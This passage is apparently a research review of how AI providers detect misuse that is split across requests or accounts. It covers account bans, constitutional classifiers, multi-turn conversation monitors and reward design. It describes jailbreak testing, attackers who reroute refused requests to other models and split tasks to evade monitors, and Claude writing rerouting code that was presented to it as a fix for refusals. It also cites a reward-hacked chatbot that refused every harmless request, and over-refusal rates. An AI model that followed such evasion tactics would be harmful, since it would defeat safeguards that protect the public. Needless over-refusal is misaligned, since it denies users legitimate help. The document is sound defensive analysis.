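Bans often work only briefly. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virology platform, its operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new names. Anthropic also says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and that when Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

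Stolen access is harder to handle. One political hacker worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid account. A monitor that kept a history for each account would have mixed the hacker's requests with those of the innocent companies that owned the keys, and blocking a key would have stopped both.

Identity checks can also fail, so the person named on a verified account may not be the one using it. A Russian-speaking group automated sign-ups that got past the identity checks of exchanges and marketplaces, and stored the verified accounts for later use.

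When someone uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the history. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The virology platform's developers did this deliberately, sending other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. This would badly weaken the experimental buffer that keeps each user's most suspicious prompts, because those prompts would never reach Anthropic. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code, which the developers had presented to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

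When attackers run models locally, the provider has no record of their use. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that attackers would run their own models by 2026 and that companies would no longer be able to see this activity. The cases from 2026 show that many attackers still wanted hosted models, and some went to great trouble to regain access. But a company's threat report cannot include attackers who stopped using hosted models altogether.

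Some attackers use both hosted models and software they run themselves. A researcher in China who used Claude to build software for military targeting also ran a model on an internal network. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and divided the work so that no single session revealed the full aim. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests and eventually banned its accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude.

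### The cost of keeping and sharing histories

Investigating an account requires a record of what its user asked. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their requests. The virology platform used a service with such an agreement to hide its users' requests, and some of those users continued to reach Claude through it after the bans. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biology.

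Ending these agreements would also affect hospitals and law firms that have good reasons to keep their requests off a provider's servers. Keeping records for a shorter time would reduce the exposure, but an attacker could spread a task over a longer period than the records cover.

Anthropic's 2026 investigation also found that three Chinese AI companies had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude, including names, email addresses, company data and, in some cases, working passwords. A long-lasting archive of conversations would hold similarly sensitive material from people who had done nothing wrong, and thieves or governments might want it. When attackers are rare, even an accurate monitor may flag mostly innocent users, so investigators would also read many innocent people's conversations.

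Companies share some of what they find. OpenAI passed on information about each stage of the job fraud to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic did the same after discovering more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to pose as real people. In two weeks, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude conducted the conversations, while other companies' models suggested replies to human workers and produced pictures. Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange. It told the other companies how the operators had used their models.

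In these cases, the companies shared findings after someone had noticed the operation and investigated it. An attacker who sends one harmless piece of a task to each of five companies may give none of them a reason to investigate. To detect such an attack directly, the companies would have to compare users' requests before they had grounds to suspect anyone. That would expose far more innocent people's conversations than sharing the results of a finished investigation.

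## Judging whole exchanges and whole conversations

Judging more of the model's current conversation is less intrusive than comparing requests across accounts or companies. Two studies from 2026 tested this approach. Anthropic built a classifier that reads each response together with its prompt, and researchers at the University of Oxford compared monitors that read a single message with monitors that read the whole conversation so far.

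### Reading the response with its prompt

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples that follow a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules on what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But separate classifiers could miss harm that was visible only in the prompt and response together.

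In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone. It then scores the response in small batches of tokens as Claude writes, using the prompt and the earlier conversation as context, and can stop the response partway.

An error-free per-response grader would already have caught the harm that the separate classifiers missed, because it always has both the prompt and the response. The exchange classifier therefore mainly reduces the errors of a real grader. It improves on an error-free one only by also using earlier turns of the same conversation.

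To test the classifiers, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a field. The outsiders tried to get answers to eight questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table compares four designs and shows how much computation each uses relative to the separate classifiers.

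| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real queries refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally robust, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about one time in four. The evidence is stronger for the three later designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. A result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in 20. However, this calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and the questions, rewards and guarded models changed between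 tests.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions. One may still exist, because the paid testers also found none against the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Spending little on harmless traffic

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, because a larger model had to read every response. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute by checking exchanges in two stages. A classifier about a third of the size read every exchange and passed roughly 10% of them to the larger one. Since a flag at the first stage led only to a second check, the small classifier could raise many false alarms without users noticing.

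The small classifier then accounted for about 77% of the computation used for screening, since it still read all the traffic. The final system replaces it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude has already calculated while writing its answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

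Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must give a score before the exchange ends. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout that paragraph. The researchers therefore average the probe's score, *z*, over 16 tokens and weight each position in an exchange in proportion to exp(*z*). A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training can then penalise the probe for missing harm later in the exchange without raising its scores for the harmless opening.

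The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do. According to Anthropic, the whole system requires about 1% more computing power, down from 23.7% for the first version.

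The researchers ran the final system on a month of real Claude traffic and found that it would refuse 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the first version. The drop is smaller in the table, where the researchers' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries. The final system refused about a third fewer than that, but more than the two designs in between.

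Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes all refusals, some of which were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate is probably a little lower. At a million queries a day, the system would wrongly refuse at most about 500. Most of these may be scientists' queries, since the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

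The system still cannot link separate conversations, so the payroll manager could ask for each total in a new one. In a risk report, Anthropic lists offline monitoring and access controls as safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, in addition to its real-time classifiers.

### From the first harmful step to the last

A monitor can connect the pieces of a task more easily when they all appear in one conversation. To measure how well this works, Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful goals that earlier researchers had split into three to thirteen requests each (median seven). Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's side of each conversation and made up the tool results. The researchers also made 583 harmless conversations and a second version of each harmful one with unrelated harmless requests mixed in.

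The monitors are language models that score suspicion from 1 to 10 as the conversation goes on. The first score to reach the cut-off is the monitor's first flag. Most earlier tests asked only whether a monitor flagged a harmful conversation somewhere. Pramod and colleagues also ask whether the first flag falls inside the harm window, which depends on three points:

- *E*, the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful.
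- *O*, the first message in which it commits to the user's final goal.
- *X*, the action that achieves the goal.

The window runs from *E* to *X*. Suppose an office agent spends its first 11 messages looking up departments and opening hours. In message 12, it says it will open Tom's personnel file, which the user has no right to see. In message 30, it says it will pin Tom's salary to the noticeboard, and in message 31 it does so. The window here runs from message 12 to message 31, so a flag at message 5 is early, and a flag at message 33 is too late to keep the salary private.

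The window starts with the agent because a request does no damage until the agent acts on it. *E* may come well before *O*. In the payroll example, opening the file already breaches privacy, even if the agent never posts the salary.

### One message or the whole conversation

The table compares four monitors, all using Gemma 4. The share caught is the highest each monitor reached while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. The last column gives each monitor's best timing result under the same limit, sometimes with a different cut-off.

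| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful conversations caught | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole conversation, for its overall intention | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotes selected from the whole conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

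Out of 1,000 harmful conversations, the single-message monitor would miss 216 and the first whole-conversation monitor would miss 44. These two monitors differ in what they judge as well as in how much context they have, so the monitor in the third row gives a fairer test of the extra context. It rates the agent's current action, as the single-message monitor does, but it also receives the earlier messages, and it would miss only 57.

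On all nine models that ran both monitors, the AUC was 0.033 to 0.089 higher for overall intention than for a single message, so the advantage does not depend on Gemma. Mixing in harmless requests made little difference, changing no monitor's AUC by more than 0.012 and lowering the share caught by at most 5 points. But the researchers added fewer than one harmless request for each harmful piece, and an attacker could add many more.

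Other studies report a larger benefit from memory. In *SpecGuard* (2026), two detectors that track the conversation had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.97 on two sets of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared with 0.68 to 0.73 for two guardrail classifiers. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.84 for a small network that carries information from turn to turn, and 0.67 for two guard models without memory. These comparisons use detectors with different designs and training, so memory may explain only part of the gap. Jailbreaks also end in a forbidden response, which a grader could catch without seeing the earlier turns.

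Rereading the whole conversation after each message takes more computation. In a conversation of 30 messages with 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 6,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything after each message processes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or 93,000. The extra computation may be manageable because small models do well at this task. The smallest one tested, with 2 billion parameters, still had an AUC of 0.94 when it judged overall intention. Asking Gemma to reason step by step made it write 49 to 80 times as much text and raised AUC by no more than 0.036. The same approach slightly lowered another model's AUC.

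The false-positive limit is a more serious obstacle. Pramod and colleagues set it at 10%, where most of their monitors had a usable cut-off. At 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma had none, because too many harmless conversations received the highest scores. Even the 78.4% for the single-message monitor is fragile, because in 12% of random redraws of the sample, no cut-off kept its false positives under 10%.

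Anthropic's final system refuses 0.05% of queries. That figure is not directly comparable with a 10% false-alarm rate for conversations, because a query is a smaller unit and Anthropic's classifiers cover a much narrower set of harms. But a provider could hardly block 10% of its harmless conversations. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chat systems, found false-alarm rates of 45% for one classifier and 16% for another. It calls the 45% rate unacceptable for clinical use, even though warnings from an imperfect classifier halved the harm.

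### Why one message can reveal so much

A monitor given one message at a time catches 78% of the harmful conversations, which is surprising because no single piece of a split task achieves the harmful goal.

One reason is that the monitor flags a conversation based on its highest-scoring message, so one revealing message among fifteen is enough. The monitor also reads the agent's messages rather than the user's requests. In these conversations, the agent usually announces what it is about to do, and the announcement can include details from earlier requests. For example, an agent's statement that it will "add Tom's salary to the notice for all staff" reveals more than a user's request that only mentions updating a file.

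Many of the steps are also harmful by themselves. Claude Opus 5 read all 1,164 harmful conversations to find *E*, and found an already harmful action in 1,059 of them (91%). In 636 of these, the agent committed to such an action before it reached the final goal. An error-free per-response grader that received the agent's actions could have stopped many of these conversations, though probably not all 1,059, because Claude Opus 5 had read the whole conversation and some actions look wrong only to a reader who knows the background. For example, opening Tom's file is harmless if Tom has asked for it.

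The benchmark therefore contains many tasks in which no single piece achieves the goal but at least one breaks a reasonable policy. On tasks like the payroll totals, where every piece is permitted, the single-message monitor would presumably do much worse, widening the gap between the two kinds of monitor.

The way Gemma wrote the conversations may also have helped the single-message monitor. Gemma's instructions included the harmful goal so that it could interpret ambiguous requests, and it sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked for the decisive step. A real agent that received only the pieces of the task might have written less revealing messages.

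Pramod and colleagues tested for this by regenerating 50 harmful conversations without the goal. The monitor flagged 40 of them, down from 42, and its AUC on the first eight messages hardly changed (from 0.885 to 0.881). However, this monitor judges the overall intention of the whole conversation, and in 34 of the 40 it first flagged a user message, which was identical in both versions. The test therefore provides little evidence about the single-message monitor, which is given only the messages that Gemma rewrote.

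### Flags that come too early

Even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the harm window in only 49.5% of harmful conversations. That figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same conversations they were testing. In a second test, they set each cut-off in advance, using a separate tenth of the harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Inside the window | Early | Late | Never flagged |
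|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 33.4 | 43.5 | 1.4 | 21.6 |
| Whole conversation, overall intention | 3.8 | 88.8 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Whole conversation, current action | 21.4 | 74.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Selected quotes | 37.8 | 52.0 | 1.9 | 8.3 |

Nearly all badly timed flags come too early, before the agent has committed to anything harmful. A stricter cut-off can therefore improve a monitor's timing, because a weak early sign may no longer trigger a flag while a stronger one inside the window still does. However, the monitor will also miss more conversations.

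The results depend partly on which harmless conversations set the cut-off. Averaged over 500 random choices of those conversations, the quotes monitor's first flag fell inside the window in 35.9% of harmful conversations, compared with 32.7% for the single-message monitor and 26.0% for the monitor that reads everything to judge the current action. Reading everything helped to identify harmful conversations but did not always help to flag them at the right time.

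Some flags count as early only because of the scoring rule. The monitor that judges overall intention also scores user messages, and it often flagged the request immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment. The window can only start at an agent's message, so these flags got no credit. When the researchers counted only the scores on agent messages, this monitor's best timing result rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, almost the same as for the monitor that judges the current action.

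Most of the other early flags also had some basis. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as searching or drafting, which the labelling rules deliberately place before the window. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. Only one had no harmful content before it.

An early flag is therefore often right about the conversation, but whether it is useful depends on what the provider does next. An early warning gives a human reviewer more time. Automatic blocking, however, stops the user when the agent has only done preparation, and an innocent user's preparation can look much the same. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes scoring detectors by how long they take to detect an attack at a set cut-off, and many of these early flags would presumably count as successes on such a measure.

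### When the agent refuses

Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors respond to what the agent does by altering 548 harmful conversations. Each altered version copies the original up to the first harmful commitment, then ends with the agent refusing. The agent has done nothing harmful in these versions, so the researchers count any flag as a false positive.

On most models, monitors that judge the agent's action flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, well above the 10% limit for ordinary harmless ones. With Gemma, the single-message monitor flagged 28.1%, and the monitor that judges the current action using the whole conversation flagged 46.9%. The monitors still ranked the conversations fairly well, giving higher scores to the completed versions than to the refused ones (AUC 0.76 to 0.91). But the cut-off the researchers had set on ordinary traffic was too low for conversations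 that start badly and end in a refusal.

The monitor for overall intention did much worse. It flagged about 95% of the refused conversations with Gemma and gave the refusals themselves an average score of 9.3 out of 10. When the agent refuses, it usually names the harm it suspects, and a monitor told to judge the intention behind the requests treats this as further evidence against the user.

These results partly repeat the findings on early flags, because the refused versions share their opening messages with the harmful originals and the researchers reused the scores for those messages. For the monitors that judge actions, almost every flag on a refused conversation falls in that shared opening.

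Whether these are false alarms is also debatable. The user did ask for pieces of a harmful task, and a provider may want to know even if the agent refused. In the virology case, one blocked request led Anthropic to a whole platform. Pramod and colleagues accept that a monitor focused on requests has grounds for suspicion here, but they object that such a flag prevents no harm and uses up reviewers' time that the provider had reserved for attacks in progress. A provider could block conversations based on the agent's actions and pass suspicious requests to investigators, though it would then need to set and test two cut-offs.

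### Conversations written by one model

Gemma wrote every agent message and tool result in the decomposition half of the benchmark. Real agents differ in how much they announce and how often they make mistakes, and real tools can fail in ways a simulation may leave out. Gemma may also have written harmful and harmless tool results in slightly different styles, which a monitor could exploit without understanding the task. Using other models as monitors reduces the worry that Gemma simply recognises its own text, but they all read the same conversations.

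The timing results depend on labels from Claude Opus 5, and no human labelled the conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of them and chose exactly the same starting message for the window in 27 (67.5%). The two models disagreed mainly over whether an action was harmful at all. The median window is only 10 messages long, so moving its start by a few messages can turn an early flag into a well-timed one. Extending the window backwards by four messages raised the best monitor's result from 49.5% to 63.3%.

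The conversations also contain no attacker who responds to the monitor. In a small test, Gemma reworded the agent's messages in 40 flagged conversations and got two of them past the monitor for overall intention. Unlike a real attacker, Gemma could not change the agent's actions or the user's requests, so the test probably understates how often an attacker could evade the monitor.

Every monitor in the study works within one conversation. Pramod and colleagues point out that an agent could divide a task among several other agents, so that a monitor on each of them would have only one piece. They suggest monitoring the agent that assigns the work, because its conversation contains every request. But a person who plans the task privately leaves no such record.

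## How written policies and training rewards treat split requests

Monitors check a model that has already learned in training which requests to answer. Developers often train it with a grader that scores one response at a time. Even if the grader makes no errors, the model learns to answer every permitted piece of a harmful task, because answering each one gets the highest score.

### Full marks for each piece

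Suppose a firm trains an assistant to answer payroll questions under a policy that forbids revealing any one person's salary. The firm uses the reward formula from OpenAI's safe-completion training, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. A manager asks for the total salary of ten people, and a correct answer scores 1. In a new conversation, she asks for the total salary of nine of them, and a correct answer again scores 1. A polite refusal would be just as safe but less helpful, so it might score 0.3.

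The assistant earns 2 points for answering both questions and 1.3 for answering only one. Since 2 is the maximum, answering both is optimal under this reward, even though it lets the manager work out Tom's salary. Training has also discouraged the assistant from withholding the second total as a precaution.

Whether a task is split into six pieces or sixty, the assistant's total reward is a sum of separate scores, none of which depends on what the answers reveal together.

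Some pieces of a split request may never reach the safety grader, because Yuan and colleagues apply the combined reward to safety-related prompts. A piece that looks like ordinary schoolwork might not count as safety-related, and training would then presumably reward only helpfulness.

### When the reward itself is wrong

A model can also earn reward by exploiting a grader's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI that shows how this differs from the payroll problem. The researchers trained a reward model on human ratings and used it to train a chatbot, which got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in their test set.

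Only a third of the harmless requests in the ratings data had a low-rated refusal, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The researchers added more low-rated refusals and trained a second chatbot, which no longer refused everything.

They could correct this reward because it was wrong about individual responses. Anyone who read one of those exchanges could tell that the refusal deserved a low score. But someone who read either payroll exchange alone would agree that it deserved full marks, so reviewing the scores one by one would not change them.

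### Yes-or-no rules

Mu and colleagues' own method, rule-based rewards, replaced most of the human safety ratings with simple judgments by a language model. A policy first sorts requests into those the chatbot should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those it should decline with sympathy, such as requests about self-harm. The grader then reads the conversation up to the user's latest message, along with one possible response. It estimates the probability that various statements about the response are true, such as that it contains an apology or that it refuses. Training adds the results to an ordinary helpfulness score:

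total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability)

If "refuses" has a weight of −2 for harmless requests and the grader assigns a 95% probability that a response refuses, the response loses 1.9 points. A permitted piece of a split task counts as a harmless request, so a chatbot that refused it would lose points. The grader can use earlier turns of the same conversation but receives nothing from other conversations.

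The largest grader that Mu and colleagues tested classified 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. With larger graders, the chatbot refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe. More accurate grading of individual responses can therefore make a model more willing to answer the pieces of a harmful task, because fewer of them are wrongly treated as violations.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

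OpenAI's safe-completion training, published in August 2025, changed how the model should handle dual-use requests, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. Yuan and colleagues give an example about fireworks. Two differently worded requests asked for the same technical details, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, answered one in full and refused the other. GPT-5 withheld the details even when given the request that o3 had answered, and offered general guidance instead.

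GPT-5 first learned from three kinds of example answers: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. A judge model with access to the policy removed unsafe examples. In the next stage, the safety and helpfulness graders each scored the final response to a prompt. A refusal can earn some reward for useful alternatives, but a direct answer usually earns more if the policy allows it.

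This training should make some split tasks harder to complete. If one piece asks for a dangerous detail in innocent words, the model should tend to leave that detail out, whether or not the user seems malicious. The training does not help with pieces like the payroll totals, whose answers contain no dangerous details.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy depended on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, but graders now assess whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may give a broad overview of common methods used by car thieves. Attackers may therefore get general answers to some requests that the model used to refuse, but fewer details.

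Yuan and colleagues report good results for individual responses. They trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were equally safe, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison of released models, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses to these prompts were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may explain only part of the gap.

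The researchers graded each response separately, so these results do not show whether an attacker could get more from several answers than from one. In Brown and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks better than it resisted decomposition.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work in which researchers train models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

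### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in its *Model Spec*. Under the April 11, 2025 version, models should follow instructions except in categories that require "refusal or extra caution". The October 27, 2025 version, which followed the release of GPT-5, uses "refusal or safe completion" instead.

The new wording gives the model a middle option when an instruction falls into one of these categories. An attacker who splits a task well tries to send only instructions outside these categories, which the general rule tells the model to obey.

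### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on January 21, 2026, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Since Claude cannot tell those users apart, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". The document adds that thinking this way can help when users split a harmful task into "more innocuous-seeming chunks". The version on Anthropic's website in June 2026 kept these passages.

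In one example from Askell and colleagues, users ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the facts are easy to find, so Claude should tell them what to avoid. Claude should hesitate if the message asks for detailed instructions for making a dangerous gas. Askell and colleagues also write that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

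This approach requires no memory. Claude might have no record that one user has already collected five other pieces, but it can allow for the chance that some users have. A per-response grader could do the same by applying a policy written with all these users in mind.

Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that the document gives little context on how Anthropic uses it in training. The constitution therefore leaves unclear whether the model that ranks responses reads one exchange or several.

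The passages also describe a goal, and Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. In Kothamasu and colleagues' office experiments, Claude Opus 5 refused nearly all the harmful tasks when given them whole but few when given them in pieces. Answering some of the pieces may have been right under the constitution, since a request to read a table or post a message usually comes from someone doing ordinary work.

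### One answer for 100,001 people

Invented numbers can show when refusing a piece makes sense. Suppose 100,000 honest people and one attacker send the same message, and the model has to treat them all alike. Answering is worthwhile if the total benefit to the honest users exceeds the expected harm that the answer adds:

expected harm = added chance that the attack succeeds × damage if it succeeds

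In the first case, the message is a question about how to put names and addresses into a batch of letters. The answer saves each honest user a few minutes, worth $2, but the attacker wants to send fake invoices. In the second case, the message is a specialised laboratory question. The answer is worth $20 to each honest user, but the attacker is planning something that could kill thousands of people, with damage valued at $100 billion.

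| | Letters | Laboratory question |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 100,000 honest users | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Damage if the attack succeeds | $50,000 | $100 billion |
| Added chance of success | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected harm | $5,000 | $10 million |
| Net effect of answering | +$195,000 | −$8 million |

Refusing to help with the letters would be a mistake, because honest users would lose 40 times as much as the attacker's victims would gain. Refusal would be justified only if there were more than 40 such attackers. Refusing the laboratory question would be right, even though its honest users would lose ten times as much as those who want help with letters, and answering it would improve the attacker's chances far less.

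The second result depends heavily on the added chance of success, and answering breaks even when that chance is one in 50,000. If one expert estimated it at one in 5,000 and another at one in 500,000, they would reach opposite conclusions. If the attacker could find the answer in a textbook, the added chance would be close to zero and the model should answer.

The number of honest users matters too. With one attacker per million users, the benefit of answering the laboratory question rises to $20 million, so answering is better unless it raises the chance of harm by more than 1 in 5,000. When an attacker breaks a task into very common questions, more honest users are asking the same questions, so refusing to answer them deprives more people of the benefit.

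A general answer may be better than either a full answer or a refusal. Suppose it gives honest users 75% of the benefit and the attacker 5% of the help. The benefit is then $1.5 million and the expected harm $500,000, which is $1 million better than refusing. Safe-completion training aims for such answers. They are possible only if honest users can do without the details the attacker needs, and Glukhov and colleagues' ceiling on usefulness is lowest where both want the same facts.

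Measuring deaths and convenience on one scale is a crude simplification, and many people would reject any trade between them. Askell and colleagues don't give a formula, but they ask Claude to weigh similar factors, including how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and how much difference Claude's answer makes.

### Judging pieces separately

The calculation can still go wrong if a model applies it to each piece without considering the others. Suppose the catastrophic attack needs all six of its pieces, and each is as useful to honest users as the laboratory question. If the other five are available, each piece adds the same one chance in 10,000. A model that judges each piece separately will therefore refuse all six, even though refusing one would be enough to stop the attack.

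Refusing all six requests prevents $10 million of expected harm but costs honest users $12 million, which is worse than answering them all. Refusing only one prevents the same harm and costs honest users $2 million.

The opposite mistake is possible if two answers are interchangeable. Suppose the attacker needs one missing fact and can get it from either. Refusing only one prevents no harm, because the attacker can use the other, so a model that judges them separately will give both. But refusing both would prevent $10 million of expected harm and cost honest users $4 million.

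A model that handles one conversation at a time cannot easily choose which of six pieces to refuse, because it would have to make the same choice in every conversation. Policy writers can make that choice once, and a per-response grader can then enforce it. But they would have to know in advance how the task could be split, and attackers may find other ways.

### Scoring the whole set

A developer could also change the reward to cover a set of answers. Suppose the payroll assistant still earns up to 1 point per answer but loses 5 points if its answers together reveal someone's salary. Giving both totals now earns 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. Giving the first and refusing the second earns 1.3. If both questions arrive in one conversation, the assistant can learn to answer the first and refuse the second.

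If the second question arrives in a new conversation, the assistant cannot tell whether the user already has the first total. Refusing earns a reward of 0.3. Answering earns 1, minus 5 if the user has the first total, so the average reward for answering is 1 − 5*f*, where *f* is the share of such users in training. The assistant earns a higher average reward by answering everyone if *f* is below 14% and by refusing everyone if *f* is above 14%.

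The assistant therefore still needs a record of earlier requests, even when training scores the set. Without one, it must give everyone the same response, and the mix of users in training determines which response it learns. If half the training examples were attacks, it would refuse to give the nine-person total to any manager drawing up a budget.

Mu and colleagues found a related effect when they scored single responses. Changing the ratio of requests the chatbot should refuse to requests it should answer made it safer but less willing to help, or the reverse. A developer who trained on sets of answers would also have to choose a ratio, and a realistic one might include too few attacks for the model to learn from.

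### Stricter rules for a few subjects

Some people want models to refuse even innocent-looking pieces of a request in the most dangerous fields. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) had a single rule against providing information hazards. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, proposed separate rules for catastrophic risks and for self-harm, because one of them needed to be "far more robust to workarounds". A reader disputed which of the two mattered more.

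Anthropic takes the strict position on weapons that could kill many people. Askell and colleagues want Claude to withhold content that gives real help with such weapons, even if the user is probably doing vaccine research. As in the laboratory example, the honest majority loses out because one attacker could do so much damage. This doesn't require refusing every piece, since many pieces give little real help by themselves.

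Others worry that such rules would turn away scientists and security workers. Yuan and colleagues call a ban on all virology questions overly conservative. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about the February 2025 version, OpenAI promises that people can explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", though models should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb. Anthropic shares this concern outside the fields with the most severe risks. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and that it need not act as the last line of defence, because Anthropic and its business customers have other safeguards.

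Mu and colleagues measured how often cautious chatbots refuse harmless requests. After they corrected the faulty ratings, the chatbot trained on human safety data produced no forbidden content in a human evaluation, but it refused 15.3% of harmless requests. The one trained with rule-based rewards refused 3.0%, and 2.7% of its responses contained forbidden content. On a public set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the first chatbot refused 4.5% and the second refused 0.5%. These results are from 2024 and cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so they are weak evidence of how often current models refuse scientists.

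Some evidence suggests that safeguards still block legitimate requests. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a real-time block "does not by itself indicate a violation", a caveat that would be unnecessary if the filters stopped only misuse. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the strictest system refused almost all of one set of harmless chemistry questions, yet its answers to other questions still helped an open model. Strict rules can therefore block much honest work and still let through answers that are useful for misuse. Limits on only the fields closest to chemical weapons might work better, since answers from those fields helped the open model most.

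Both sides could accept stricter rules more easily if honest specialists had another way to get answers. Suppose 80% of the 100,000 people with the laboratory question could pass an identity check and get a full answer. Refusing everyone else would cost $400,000 instead of $2 million, and would be justified if the answer raised the attacker's chance of success by more than 1 in 250,000. This assumes the attacker cannot pass the check.
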